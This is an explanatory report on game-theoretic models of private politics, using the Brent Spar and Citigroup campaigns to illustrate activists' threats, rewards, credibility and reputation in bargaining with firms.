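# Game-theoretic models of bargaining between activists and firms

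## Private politics and the games used to study it

Private politics is the attempt to change a firm's conduct by direct pressure or cooperation, without using law or government. A typical case began in the summer of 2000, when Greenpeace campaigned against Coca-Cola, a sponsor of the Sydney Olympics, for cooling its dispensing machines with hydrofluorocarbons, gases that warm the climate. Greenpeace designed a poster of Coke's polar bears on a melting ice cap and urged the public to paste copies on Coke machines, rather than lobbying the Australian government or the US Congress for a ban. Coca-Cola promised to drop the gases by the 2004 Games in Athens. David Baron, a political economist at Stanford, describes the campaign for a general audience in *Going Head to Head* (2003).

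Lobbying aims at a rule that binds every firm and that the state enforces. A promise like Coca-Cola's binds one firm, and the activist has to enforce it if the firm breaks it. In this literature, an "activist" is an organisation that values a change in a firm's practices and can harm or reward the firm. Private politics also differs from the shareholder activism of hedge funds, which press companies directly to raise the value of the shares they hold. Activists in private politics may own shares too. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) describes how the animal-rights group PETA seeks better treatment of chickens by buying stock in McDonald's and Burger King, because a shareholder can threaten to put a resolution to the annual meeting.

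Baron named the subject and built its first models. In *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (2001), he modeled an activist who wants a firm to change how it produces, for the benefit of people whose interests the activist supports. The activist's power comes from the chance that the public will take its side. Baron also separated three reasons a firm might behave well: good conduct is profitable, the firm is altruistic, or an activist has threatened it. In *Private Politics* (2003), he laid out a research agenda. He used "private" to mean that the parties do not rely on lawmaking or the courts, and "politics" to mean that people are trying to impose their will on others. He sketched four models, covering the contest for public support, consumers' decisions about joining a boycott, the bargaining that ends it, and the arrangement the two sides live under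 afterwards.

### Greenpeace and the Brent Spar

Shell UK no longer needed the Brent Spar, an oil-storage tank 453 feet high that weighed about 14,500 tons. It planned to sink the tank at sea, with the British government's approval. *Shell survives* (1995), an article in the left-wing Weekly Worker, put the cost of sinking it at £11.8 million and of dismantling it on land at perhaps £50 million. Greenpeace, which had 3.1 million contributors and a budget of about $140 million, learned of the plan in the summer of 1994. It saw an issue that anyone who sorted their rubbish could understand.

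On 30 April 1995, fourteen Greenpeace activists landed on the Brent Spar with nine journalists, who sent out pictures by satellite. The occupation lasted about three weeks, and German television covered it heavily. Shell Germany had not chosen the disposal plan, but it had petrol stations, and drivers could fill up elsewhere at almost no extra cost. A Greenpeace campaigner told Shell Germany's executives that 85 percent of motorists would join a boycott. When they answered that studies favoured deep-sea disposal, he replied that the average driver would not follow the technical details.

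The boycott reached full strength in June. Estimates of Shell's lost sales vary. Baron reports that German sales fell by 20 to 30 percent, and by as much as 40 percent in some areas. Times Higher Education reported a fall of 10 to 20 percent across Shell's 1,700 German stations over ten days, while Greenpeace's own history of the affair, *Brent Spar*, puts it at about 50 percent. The mayor of Leipzig banned Shell petrol from city vehicles. Shell turned water cannon on a Greenpeace helicopter, which brought more television coverage. Shell Germany hinted that the project might stop while Shell UK kept towing the Spar towards the dump site. On 19 June the German economics minister said that his ministry would join the boycott, and on 20 June, less than two months after the first landing, Shell gave in. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) reproduces the statement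 in which Shell said its position had become "untenable".

After Greenpeace won, two scientists wrote in *Nature* that dumping the Spar would probably have done minimal harm. Greenpeace had estimated that the Spar held 5,000 tons of oil sludge, compared with Shell's figure of 100, and in September it admitted that its estimates were wrong and apologised. Shell still stuck to its decision not to dump the Spar, which became part of a quay in Norway. Shell had conceded because refusing had become expensive, and that expense did not depend on whether Greenpeace had its facts right. In the models, too, an activist's victory is a gain to the activist but does not necessarily make anyone else better off.

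### The Rainforest Action Network and Citigroup

The Rainforest Action Network (RAN) was much smaller than Citigroup, which had assets of $1.2 trillion. RAN had 10,000 members and a budget of $2.0 million in 2003, according to *Strategic Activism* (Baron and Yurday, 2004), one of several teaching cases the pair wrote about the group. Citigroup was the world's largest lender for big infrastructure projects, including some pipelines, mines and logging operations in rainforests. It also issued credit cards, which students could cut up in protest, so it had more to fear from them than a bank that only financed projects. A RAN campaigner told The Dominion (2004) that the group "saw vulnerability" in Citigroup's wish to be the best-known consumer bank in the world.

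The Rainforest Action Network (RAN) wrote to Citigroup on 13 April 2000, asking it to stop funding fossil-fuel extraction and the destruction of forests. The bank met with RAN for two years without deciding anything. Meanwhile, RAN campaigned at universities for boycotts of the bank's credit cards and recruitment events. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Rainforest Action Network defends forests, climate against Citigroup, 2000-2004* lists protests in 12 countries in April 2001 and actions at more than 60 American colleges in February 2002. The bank still did not change its position. RAN's campaign manager, Ilyse Hogue, told Baron and Yurday for *Anatomy of a Corporate Campaign* (2004) that she had been convinced nobody with decision-making power was paying attention, and Egorov and Harstad describe the group as almost ready to give up.

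Then Citigroup got into trouble over its dealings with the collapsed energy company Enron and the conduct of its star telecoms analyst, Jack Grubman. RAN saw that a bank with a damaged name had more to lose and stepped up the pressure. By spring 2003 its activists were canvassing the home town of the chief executive, Sandy Weill. He was close to retirement, and Baron and Yurday report that RAN thought it could put his legacy at risk. Protesters disrupted his appearance at Cornell on 2 April. In television advertisements that followed, Susan Sarandon and other actors read out the names of customers who had destroyed their cards. Lobe (2003) reported in *Citigroup Yields to Pressure from Environmentalists* that Citigroup called the advertisements "highly misleading and inaccurate". On 11 April, four days before the annual shareholder meeting, the bank contacted RAN. *A Green Peace*, in In These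 Times, records what RAN called a "ceasefire" and Citigroup called a "new phase in an ongoing dialogue".

The settlement took another six months to write. In their statement of understanding, Rainforest Action Network and Citigroup (2003) listed four initiatives:

- strict conditions on lending for projects in critical natural habitats, and no finance for commercial logging in primary tropical moist forest;
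- no loans to companies that the bank knew to be breaking logging laws;
- a search for investments in sustainable forestry and renewable energy;
- annual reporting of greenhouse gas emissions from the power projects it financed.

The last paragraph adds that these principles create no rights for RAN, so RAN could not sue if the bank backslid. Its remedy was to start campaigning again. The two sides announced the policy together on 22 January 2004. *Green Finance Campaign Bags Citigroup*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that RAN also wrote to ten other financial institutions, telling them to "meet or beat" the policy. In 2011 RAN complained that Citigroup had raised $34 billion for the coal and oil industry the year before and was not keeping its promise.

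### A campaign as a game

In economics, a game consists of players, the moves open to them, and a payoff to each player for each possible outcome. In both stories the main players are an activist and a firm. The activist makes a demand and threatens a campaign, the firm concedes or refuses, and after a refusal the activist either campaigns or drops the matter. The activist's payoff depends on how much it values the change and what the campaign costs it. The firm loses money if it makes the change (about £38 million for Shell, on the figures above), and a campaign does it harm, h. This harm need not consist of lost sales. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King 2011) distinguishes disruption of a firm's business from disruption of its image through the media. Shell suffered a lot of both, while Citigroup seems to have worried mostly about its reputation.

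In a numerical example, the change is worth 10 to the activist and costs the firm 4. A campaign harms the firm by 6 and costs the activist 2. For simplicity, a firm that has refused once never gives in later.

| How the game ends | Activist's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Firm concedes | 10 | −4 |
| Firm refuses, activist campaigns | −2 | −6 |
| Firm refuses, activist walks away | 0 | 0 |

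The firm refuses the demand, even though it would lose 4 by conceding and 6 if the activist campaigned. We can see why by working back from the last move, a method known as backward induction. Once the firm has refused, the activist can campaign and lose 2, or walk away and lose nothing, so it walks away. The firm anticipates this and refuses, because it then loses nothing instead of 4. The threat fails because carrying it out would also hurt the activist.

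The game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the activist plans to campaign after any refusal and the firm concedes. Neither side could do better by changing its own plan alone, but the activist would abandon its plan if the firm actually refused. Game theorists rule out such cases by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is its best choice from every point in the game tree onwards, including points that play never reaches. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game, the firm refuses and the activist walks away.

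Change one number and the result flips. Campaigns can bring an activist publicity and new members, a possibility that Egorov and Harstad build into their model. If these are worth 3, campaigning yields 3 − 2 = 1, which beats walking away. The threat is now credible, the firm concedes, and no campaign takes place. (A reputation for carrying out threats can do the same work.)

So far each side knows everything about the other, and on these numbers a campaign never happens. Innes (2004), in *A Theory of Consumer Boycotts under Symmetric Information and Imperfect Competition*, reads Baron's 2001 paper the same way: with shared information, activists make demands that firms rationally accept, and boycotts are unlikely. One way for the theory to account for campaigns is private information, where a player knows something about itself, its "type", that the other can only guess at. Suppose the firm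 cannot tell whether it faces the activist who loses 2 by campaigning or the one who gains 1, and thinks each equally likely. If it refuses, it has a one-half chance of losing 6, an average loss of 3, which is less than the 4 it would lose by conceding. So it refuses, and half the time the activist campaigns. Both sides then end up worse off than if the firm had conceded: the firm loses 6 instead of 4, and the activist gets 1 instead of 10. The firm would concede only if it thought the chance of facing the activist who gains from campaigning was above two thirds. Activists, in turn, cannot tell which firms will fight even when they would lose less by conceding.

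Timing can also make behaviour hard to predict. Suppose the firm and the determined activist choose at the same time, the firm whether to change and the activist whether to launch a campaign. Launching against a firm that is already changing gives the activist 8, because it gets the change but wastes 2 on a campaign that does the firm no harm. No pair of definite choices is stable. If the firm is sure to change, the activist prefers to save its money. But if no campaign is coming, the firm prefers to stay as it is, which makes the activist want to launch, which in turn makes the firm want to change. The equilibrium is in mixed strategies, meaning that each side acts with a probability that leaves the other indifferent. The activist launches with probability 2/3, so staying put costs the firm 6 × 2/3 = 4 on average, the same as changing. The firm changes with probability 1/3, which gives the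 activist 10/3 on average whether it launches or waits.

Mixed strategies make sense as long as neither side can predict the other, even if nobody tosses a coin. Oddly, if the harm rises from 6 to 8, the activist launches a campaign less often, with probability 1/2, because a smaller chance of a more harmful campaign is enough to keep the firm indifferent. Egorov and Harstad find the same effect in a much richer model.

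### The campaigns nobody sees

In the version of the tree with a credible threat, the firm changes only because of the threat, and newspapers have nothing to report. This is a major reason to use a formal model. Baron compares the threat to the presidential veto. Presidents veto few bills, but Congress writes bills with the veto in mind, so the number of vetoes is a poor measure of the veto's importance. Similarly, many firms adopt policies in advance to avoid becoming targets.

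Suppose activists threaten 100 firms. Sixty give in quietly, and 10 of the 40 that refuse give in after a campaign. A researcher who studies only the campaigns will report a success rate of 25 percent, even though 70 of the 100 firms gave in. The 40 firms in the sample are also atypical, because they are the ones that had reason to refuse.

A second bias runs in the opposite direction. Baron points out that the boycotts people remember are mostly the ones that worked, and he guesses that a full record would show most boycotts failing. Brayden King finds that media attention is the best predictor of a boycott's success, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, so a sample drawn from newspapers is likely to lean towards successes too. It will also be small. According to *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (UT News, 2017), the six largest US newspapers mentioned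 only 213 boycotts between 1990 and 2007, whereas Innes, using specialist boycott newsletters, counts more than 200 firms under boycott in the United States between 1988 and 1995 alone.

Studies of share prices have not settled the matter either. Baron reviews one study that found that the announcement of 40 boycotts between 1969 and 1991 significantly lowered the targets' share prices, and another that found that the market value of 54 targets significantly rose.

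## The demand, the threatened harm and the promised reward

The game tree above fixed the firm's loss from conceding at 4 and its loss from a campaign at 6. Real activists choose how much to ask for and how much harm to threaten, and some also offer the firm something in return. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) models these choices. A campaign in the model consists of a demand, a reward r that the activist promises if the firm complies, and a harm h that it threatens if the firm refuses. The reward might be a public endorsement or free advice from the activist's experts.

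### What the firm will accept

Let x measure how good the firm's practices are in the activist's eyes. The firm now operates at x₀ and the activist demands a higher level, x_D. Better practices cost money, so the firm's profit π(x) falls as x rises. If the firm concedes, it earns the lower profit plus the reward. If it refuses, it keeps its present profit but suffers the harm. So it concedes when

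π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h.

The firm will spend up to r + h, the promised reward plus the threatened harm, on changing its practices. A dollar of either is equally persuasive to the firm, but the two differ for the activist, which pays for the reward only if the firm gives in and for the harm only if the firm refuses.

Some firms refuse whatever the activist offers or threatens. Baron and Diermeier call these firms recalcitrant and the others responsive. The activist cannot tell which kind it faces and knows only the probability p that the firm is responsive. If v(x) is the value it puts on the firm's practices, c(r) the cost of delivering the reward and g(h) the cost of inflicting the harm, its expected payoff is

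p[v(x_D) − c(r)] + (1 − p)[v(x₀) − g(h)].

This assumes that the activist keeps its word, including any threat to punish, an assumption the next section examines. The activist will also demand the largest change the firm will accept, because if r + h exceeded the cost of the change to the firm, the activist could demand more without raising r or h.

### A worked example

To get actual numbers out of this we need to say what the functions look like. Suppose each unit of improvement is worth γ to the activist and costs the firm η. A reward costs the activist αr² and a harm costs it βh². The squares mean that a very small reward or threat is almost free, and that each addition costs more than the last. The improvement the activist can demand is then (r + h)/η, and its net gain from the campaign, compared with doing nothing, is

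G = p[γ(r + h)/η − αr²] − (1 − p)βh².

Now raise the reward slightly. The activist can demand a little more, which is worth pγ/η on average, and the extra reward costs it 2pαr on average. It should stop raising the reward when these are equal. The p cancels, because the activist enjoys the improvement and pays the reward in the same event, namely when the firm concedes. With the threat, the p does not cancel. The extra benefit is again pγ/η, but the extra cost is 2(1 − p)βh, since the activist pays only when the firm refuses. The best reward and threat are therefore

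r = γ/(2ηα) and h = pγ/(2ηβ(1 − p)).

When γ = 2 and η = α = β = 1, these simplify to r = 1 and h = p/(1 − p).

| Responsiveness p | Reward | Threatened harm | Improvement demanded | Activist's net gain | Cost of carrying out the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 81 |

In the row for p = 0.75, the firm makes an improvement worth 8 to the activist three times out of four, for an average benefit of 6. Giving the reward reduces the activist's payoff by 1 three times out of four, and carrying out the harm reduces it by 9 the remaining time. These reductions average 0.75 + 2.25 = 3, which leaves the activist a net gain of 3.

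The responsive firm spends 4 on the improvement and receives a reward of 1, so it loses 3, the same as if it had refused. The reward doesn't raise its profits because the activist demands enough extra to offset the whole reward.

The threats in the table grow quickly as p rises. At p = 0.99, the activist would threaten a harm of 99, which would cost it 9,801 to inflict. It threatens so much because it would hardly ever have to carry out the threat. A harm of 1 has an expected cost of 0.5 when p = 0.5, but only 0.01 when p = 0.99. The activist therefore raises the threat until a further increase would add too much to the expected cost. As p approaches 1, the threat grows without limit.

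No real campaign works like this, partly because a firm can lose only so much. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lambert-Mogiliansky (2022), in *Radical Activism and Self-regulation*, assume that an attack can never cost a firm more than its whole profit. A fixed p is also odd, because it means a firm is as likely to concede to a demand for 100 as to a demand for 2, provided the reward and the threat grow to match. Baron (2016), in *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism*, instead makes a campaign's chance of success depend on the firm's vulnerability and its current practices. It seems safest to keep the direction of the result (more responsive firms face bigger demands and harsher threats) and ignore the numbers near p = 1.

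### Why campaigns are mostly negative

Greenpeace offered Shell no reward for dismantling the Brent Spar on land. Abito, Besanko and Diermeier (2014) write in *Private Politics and Public Interest* that most corporate campaigns rely on threatened harm alone, but they refer readers to Baron and Diermeier for the details, so this is not an independent count. Baron and Diermeier offer several explanations for the reliance on harm, some more convincing than others.

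An activist who wants less logging does not want to make logging more profitable. Baron and Diermeier argue that rewards alone can do this and so attract investment, whereas harm drives investment out of the industry. The claim about harm follows directly from the model, since both kinds of firm lose h. The claim about rewards is less well supported. If the activist makes no threat, it demands an improvement that costs exactly r, so the firm neither gains nor loses. Rewards attract investment only if firms keep part of them, and in the basic model they never do.

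A better explanation, I think most readers would agree on seeing the table, is selection. 

Activists choose their targets, and they gain most from targeting responsive firms. At p = 0.25 the promised reward is three times the threatened harm, while at p = 0.75 the harm is three times the reward. An activist choosing between these two firms targets the second, so the campaigns that take place are harsher than the average possible campaign. The main assumption is that the activist has a fair idea of each firm's p.

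Baron and Diermeier also point out that delivering a reward may have drawbacks for the activist. This is plausible for a group that has spent years attacking an industry and would lose supporters by praising one of its members, but less so for other groups. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* describes how the Environmental Defense Fund began working with Wal-Mart in 2005 to shrink its environmental footprint, and how the World Wildlife Fund offers its expertise to a single firm in an industry through its Climate Savers programme. Threats may matter even in these partnerships, because a respectable partner partly shields a firm from angrier groups. In the paper's online experiment, participants playing firms offered the cooperative activist more when the confrontational one threatened greater harm.

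In the worked example, the first bit of reward costs the activist almost nothing, so the activist should always promise at least a small reward. If campaigns rely on harm alone, this part of the example is wrong, and even the smallest reward must cost the activist more than it brings in (more than γ/η = 2 per unit, on the numbers above). Or perhaps campaigns do offer small rewards and nobody counts them. RAN's joint announcement with Citigroup, for instance, was presumably worth something to the bank.

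The remaining explanation, discussed in a later section, is that the prospect of harm can push firms to improve before anyone campaigns against them. The prospect of a reward would do little to encourage this, since a firm that expects a reward for improving has a reason to wait for it.

Baron and Diermeier conclude that activists who only offer rewards can still coexist with those who only make threats and those who do both. At p = 0.75, the net gain is 0.75 for an activist limited to rewards, 2.25 for one limited to threats, and 3 for one that uses both. Each activist's net gain equals its spending, so a donor who cares about results per dollar has no reason to prefer one to another. This equality depends on the example's assumptions that benefits rise linearly and costs rise with the square. Whenever both hold, the best choice yields a total benefit of twice the cost.

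### Silver or lead

Drug cartels often sent Colombian judges and officials involved in the war on drugs a message in their first week in office, *plata o plomo* (silver or lead), meaning a bribe or a bullet. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models this offer with a pressure group that wants a favour from an official. Granting the favour harms the official by an amount c, which might be a bad conscience or the risk of prison. The official grants it when r + h ≥ c, where r is the bribe and h is the punishment for refusing. With some probability the official cannot accept, and the group then has to carry out the punishment.

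This model is nearly the same as Baron and Diermeier's. The important difference is that the favour is all or nothing. Once the bribe and the threatened harm h add up to c, the group gains nothing from a bigger threat, so it never benefits from raising h above c.

Suppose the activist in the earlier example wants one particular change, which costs the firm 2 and is worth 4 to the activist. With the same costs for rewards and threats, the cheapest combination that adds up to 2 is a reward of 2(1 − p) and a threat of 2p. At p = 0.5, the reward and the threat are both 1, as before. At p = 0.75, the reward falls to 0.5 and the threat rises to only 1.5, instead of 3. The threat no longer grows without limit as p approaches 1. At p = 0.99, the threat is 1.98, the reward is 0.02, and the whole campaign costs the activist about 0.04 on average.

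The effect of cheaper threats also depends on whether the demand is divisible. Suppose social media halve the cost of harming a firm, so that β = 0.5, and let p = 0.5. With a divisible demand, the activist doubles the threat from 1 to 2, leaves the reward at 1 and asks for an improvement of 3 instead of 2. With an all-or-nothing demand, it cannot ask for more, so it saves money by cutting the reward from 1 to 0.67 and raising the threat from 1 to 1.33. Dal Bó and colleagues use this substitution of threats for rewards to help explain why bribes and campaign contributions are often tiny compared with the favours they buy.

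An activist with a divisible demand always has some campaign worth running, even against a very stubborn firm, because it can ask for very little. That is not true when the demand is all or nothing. For example, if a change costs the firm 8 and is worth 16 to the activist, then on the same assumptions, campaigning for it is worthwhile only if p is above 0.75.

The Brent Spar was close to an all-or-nothing case, because Shell would either sink it or not. The harm to Shell only had to outweigh the extra cost of not sinking it, about £38 million, and any more would have been wasted. RAN's demands on Citigroup were divisible, because the settlement could have covered more or fewer types of forest and set stricter or looser lending conditions. A stronger threat could therefore win a stronger policy.

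### Extortion and ordinary bargains

A campaign that offers only a reward is an ordinary bargain, in which either side can walk away no worse off than before. If the activist also threatens harm h, the firm loses h by walking away, and on the activist's best terms it also loses h by agreeing. The official in *Plata o Plomo?* is in the same position, and Dal Bó and colleagues show that able people will then avoid public office. Baron and Diermeier similarly argue that investors will avoid a threatened industry.

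Chiroleu-Assouline and Lambert-Mogiliansky credit Baron and Diermeier with noticing that private politics resembles extortion, and go further themselves by describing their activist as in effect "selling" each firm a guarantee that it will not be a target. The same equations describe both practices, but they differ in who benefits. An extortionist keeps the money, whereas none of the four initiatives in Citigroup's settlement was a payment to RAN. The means usually differ too, since it is legal for drivers to boycott a petrol company. Legality does not separate the two cleanly, however, because a blackmailer may also threaten something legal, such as publishing a true story, and the activists in *Radical Activism and Self-regulation* stage blockades and sometimes commit sabotage.

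Another test is whether the campaign does more good than harm overall, and here the worked example gives a slightly uncomfortable answer. Suppose the activist is right about what the improvement is worth to society. At p = 0.5 the activist gains 1 and the firm loses 1. At p = 0.75 the activist gains 3 and the firm loses 3. The improvement is worth twice what it costs, yet punishing the recalcitrant firms uses up the entire surplus. With η, α and β still equal to 1, the total comes out positive only if γ is above 2. (This is too harsh where the firm's loss is a rival's gain, as when Shell's customers drove on to the next petrol station.)

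Abito and colleagues study the question in a richer model, in which campaigns damage a firm's reputation over several periods. They too find that a campaign can raise total welfare only if the social benefit of curbing the harmful practice is high enough. If the concession only moves money from the firm to someone else, the campaign always lowers welfare. Their example is a study of Indonesian suppliers to brands such as Nike and Adidas, where wages rose by 30 percent relative to domestic manufacturers, with no detectable loss of jobs. The welfare calculation gives a dollar paid to a factory worker no more weight than a dollar paid to a shareholder, and Abito and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if the worker's dollar counted for more.

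### Haggling and hidden costs

In Baron and Diermeier's model, the activist makes one offer, which the firm can only accept or reject. Real settlements, like RAN's with Citigroup, involve more negotiation. Dal Bó and colleagues call the take-it-or-leave-it offer a simplification and report that their results still hold if the official in their model has some bargaining power.

If the firm in Baron and Diermeier's example can always bargain the demand down to half of what it would have been willing to pay for, the results keep the same direction but the amounts change a lot. At p = 0.75, the activist gets less for every dollar of reward or threat, so it halves them to 0.5 and 1.5 respectively. The improvement falls from 4 to 1 and the activist's gain from 3 to 0.75. The firm spends 1 and receives 0.5, for a net loss of 0.5, compared with 1.5 if it had refused. It now keeps part of the reward,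 which is the condition that the argument about investment depends on.

How much a firm can bargain depends on whether the activist can turn to another firm. An activist that can take only one partner in an industry can offer the deal to a competitor instead, which brings the negotiation closer to the take-it-or-leave-it case. A firm is in a stronger position when no other firm can make the change.

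The activist in the model also knows what compliance would cost. Suppose instead that a unit of improvement costs the firm either 1 or 2, with equal chances, and that only the firm knows which. If the activist knew too, it would gain 3 from a low-cost firm and 0.75 from a high-cost one at p = 0.75, or 1.875 on average. Without that knowledge, its best single offer is the one designed for the high-cost firm: a demand of 1, a reward of 0.5 and a threat of 1.5. It gains 0.75 whichever firm it faces. The low-cost firm makes an improvement of only 1 when it would have agreed to 2, so every firm has a reason to exaggerate its costs.

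Firms may also know better than the activist how badly a campaign would hurt them. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lambert-Mogiliansky analyse this case, and a simple version shows the effect. Suppose a campaign would cost a firm anything from 0 to 6, with all values equally likely, and would have no net cost to the activist. If the activist could see each firm's vulnerability, it would demand concessions costing exactly that much, which is 3 on average. Since it cannot, it has to make the same demand of every firm. Its best choice is a concession costing 3, which half the firms accept, so the average falls to 1.5. A firm that would have lost 5 to a campaign loses only 3. The firms that would have lost less than 3 refuse, and the activist, if it has the resources, campaigns against all of them, even though they are the firms a campaign hurts least.

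## When an activist's threat is credible

The worked examples above assumed that the activist does what it says. In a campaign, the activist asks the firm to believe three promises: that it will inflict the harm if the firm refuses, deliver the reward if the firm complies, and then make no further demands.

If the two sides will never meet again and nobody else is watching, the threat fails for the same reason as in the first game above. Once the firm has refused, punishing it only costs the activist money. The promised reward fails too, because once the firm has made the improvement, the activist can save money by withholding the reward. The firm expects both, so it changes nothing.

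An activist can make a promised reward credible more easily than a threatened punishment. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2005), in *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available*, point out that a bribe and a favour can be exchanged at the same time, so neither side has to trust the other. RAN and Citigroup did something similar when they announced the bank's new policy together. An activist can't do this with a punishment, because it comes after the firm has refused.

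### What repetition repairs

An activist that expects to run more campaigns has something to lose by breaking its word. Suppose it runs one campaign after another, each against a new firm just like the last. Every firm can see whether the activist has kept its word so far, and after a single lapse no firm believes it again. The discount factor δ is what a gain of 1 from the next campaign is worth to the activist today. If each campaign brings a net gain of G, all the future ones together are worth

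δG + δ²G + δ³G + … = δG/(1 − δ).

With α = β = 1 and the other numbers as before, the harm h and the gain G both equal p/(1 − p), and inflicting the harm costs h². The activist therefore punishes a refusal only if h² ≤ δG/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ p. The reward costs 1, so the activist pays it only if 1 ≤ δG/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − p. Neither condition depends on γ or η.

The exact thresholds depend on the example's functional forms, but they illustrate a more general result. Baron and Diermeier show that in an infinitely repeated game, a sufficiently patient activist can run the campaign that would be best in a single encounter if firms believed it. For any given δ, though, the activist won't carry out the threatened harm once p is high enough. In the example, the cost of inflicting the harm rises with the square of p/(1 − p), while the gain from a campaign rises only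 in proportion to p/(1 − p). At p = 0.9, punishing one firm costs 81, as much as nine campaigns bring in. At p = 0.25, the problem is delivering the reward, which costs 1 when a whole campaign brings in only 0.33.

This condition is easier to meet when the activist campaigns more often. A group that discounts the future at 5 percent a year and campaigns annually has a δ of about 0.95. If it campaigns every five years, δ is 0.78, which is enough at p = 0.75 but not at p = 0.9. If the group also has a 10 percent chance of folding each year, δ falls to 0.46, which is too low even at p = 0.5.

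An activist that is too impatient for the ideal campaign can still run a smaller one. With p = 0.9 and δ = 0.8, the largest credible harm is about 5.6 instead of 9. The activist demands an improvement of 6.6 instead of 10, and its net gain falls from 9 to 7.8. The threat never rises above about 8.5, however responsive the target is. This limit rules out the absurd threats that appeared near p = 1 in the last section.

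The assumption that one lapse destroys all of an activist's credibility is probably too strong. Firms might still trust the activist's promises of reward after it failed to carry out a punishment. At p = 0.75, the activist would then lose 2.25 per future campaign instead of 3, and δ would have to be at least 0.8 instead of 0.75. Firms may also find it hard to tell a half-hearted campaign from a full one, which makes shirking even more tempting.

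### Building a record

If everyone knew which campaign would be the last, reputation couldn't make the activist's threat credible. The activist wouldn't punish a refusal in the last campaign, so it would have no reputation to protect in the one before, and so on back to the first. Dal Bó and colleagues avoid this by assuming that targets don't know whether the activist is tough or weak. A tough activist always punishes a refusal. A weak one immediately loses more than it gains by punishing, but it may still punish early targets so that later ones think it is tough.

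In their numerical illustration, giving in costs each target 3, and a punishment costs the target 1.3 and the activist 1. Suppose that targets put the chance of a tough activist at 10 percent and that nobody has refused yet. Their formulas then give the following:

| Targets left, including this one | Chance that a refusal brings punishment | Reward needed for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 100% | 1.70 |
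| 4 | 69% | 2.11 |
| 3 | 30% | 2.61 |
| 2 | 13% | 2.83 |
| 1 | 10% | 2.87 |

With five targets left, a weak activist behaves exactly like a tough one. With ten left, it would behave that way even if targets thought there was only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it was tough. Dal Bó and colleagues stress that the activist benefits from its reputation even when it faces just two targets, but on these numbers the benefit is a saving of 0.04 on the first reward.

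Anything that raises the initial suspicion of toughness is worth having. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that this is why some groups recruit people known for direct action, and why the marine conservation group Sea Shepherd makes so much of its leaders' histories. (Firms can cultivate a reputation for toughness too, as a later section explains.)

Activist investors, who press companies for profit, provide some evidence that a reputation for fighting is valuable. Their main threat is a proxy fight, a contest for shareholders' votes. Johnson and Swem (2019), in *Reputation and Investor Activism*, estimate a model in which each investor meets a sequence of target firms. Investors with a strong reputation for fighting start 3.5 times as many campaigns and obtain 85 percent more settlements. They attribute 19 percent of proxy fights to the wish to build a reputation. A research summary on the CLS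 Blue Sky Blog adds that 91 percent of campaigns involve no proxy fight, yet managers often give way. This is what we would expect if credible threats rarely need to be carried out, though hedge funds, unlike Greenpeace, also have their own money at stake.

### Coming back for more

An activist that profits from campaigning can easily make credible threats but struggles to promise credibly that it will stop. In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) analyse a threatener that can carry out its threat only once and cannot bind itself either to punish or to hold back. If punishing would benefit the threatener and the game has a known last period, the threatener will punish whether or not the victim pays, so the victim pays nothing and is punished. If the game has no last period, the victim can pay in instalments, and the threatener holds back to receive the next one.

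Suppose an activist would gain 1 by publishing a damaging report about a firm, and values a gain next year at 0.8 times the same gain now (δ = 0.8). A concession worth 0.25 to the activist every year is just enough to stop it from publishing, because the concessions from next year onward are worth 0.25 × 0.8/0.2 = 1 today. A single concession worth 5 would not be enough, because the activist would lose nothing by publishing after receiving it. Citigroup's promises about future lending were more like the yearly concessions, while Shell's dismantling of the Brent Spar was more like the single concession, since Shell could hardly reverse it.

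Baron and Diermeier argue that an activist who targets a series of firms also has a reason not to exploit those that give in, because later targets will notice. Fear of being exploited can also stop a firm from improving before any campaign begins, as discussed in the section on self-regulation.

It matters even more when the firm can fight back. In Baron and Diermeier's model of a contested campaign, the firm puts in fighting effort f, and the activist wins with probability

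q = θh/(θh + f),

where θ measures the public's support for the campaign. Doubling public support helps the activist's chances as much as doubling the harm.

Even a responsive firm may choose to fight an activist that cannot restrain itself after a victory. Suppose θ = 1 and h = 4, each unit of effort costs the firm 1, and we ignore any damage during the fight itself. After any victory, the activist demands as much as it can get, say a change that costs the firm 16. Giving in at once counts as a victory for the activist, so the firm loses 16 for certain. If the firm fights with an effort of 4, the activist wins only half the time, and the firm's expected loss falls to 8 + 4 = 12.

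Now suppose the activist can commit to not raising its demand after winning. The firm will grant any demand that costs it up to 4, because fighting such a small demand would cost more than it saved. If the demand costs 4, the firm loses 4 instead of 12. The activist also gains. If each unit of change is worth 2 to it and the harm costs it 16, as in the earlier example, it gets 8 without a fight. A fight would leave it with nothing on average, because the benefit of 16 would equal the cost.

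Baron and Diermeier reach the same conclusion more generally. The target fights unless the activist can commit to its campaign, in which case responsive firms concede immediately and only recalcitrant ones fight. If the cost of fighting is linear, as it is here, an activist that can commit also runs a less aggressive campaign than one that cannot.

### Choosing a zealous leader

Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that extortionists can make their threats believable by hiring sadists to do the collecting. An activist group can use a milder version of this tactic by appointing a leader who gets satisfaction from punishing firms that refuse its demands. In the first game in this report, the firm ignored the activist because campaigning would have cost the activist 2. If the leader's satisfaction is worth 3, the leader gains 1 by campaigning, so the firm has reason to concede. If only a fraction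 p of firms are responsive, the members get 10 from each responsive firm and lose 2 on each of the others, so they benefit on average from appointing such a leader when p is above one sixth.

A leader who enjoys punishing firms makes a threat credible only if the firm knows who the leader is and the members cannot remove the leader after the firm refuses. The firm may also doubt such a leader's promise to stop the punishment.

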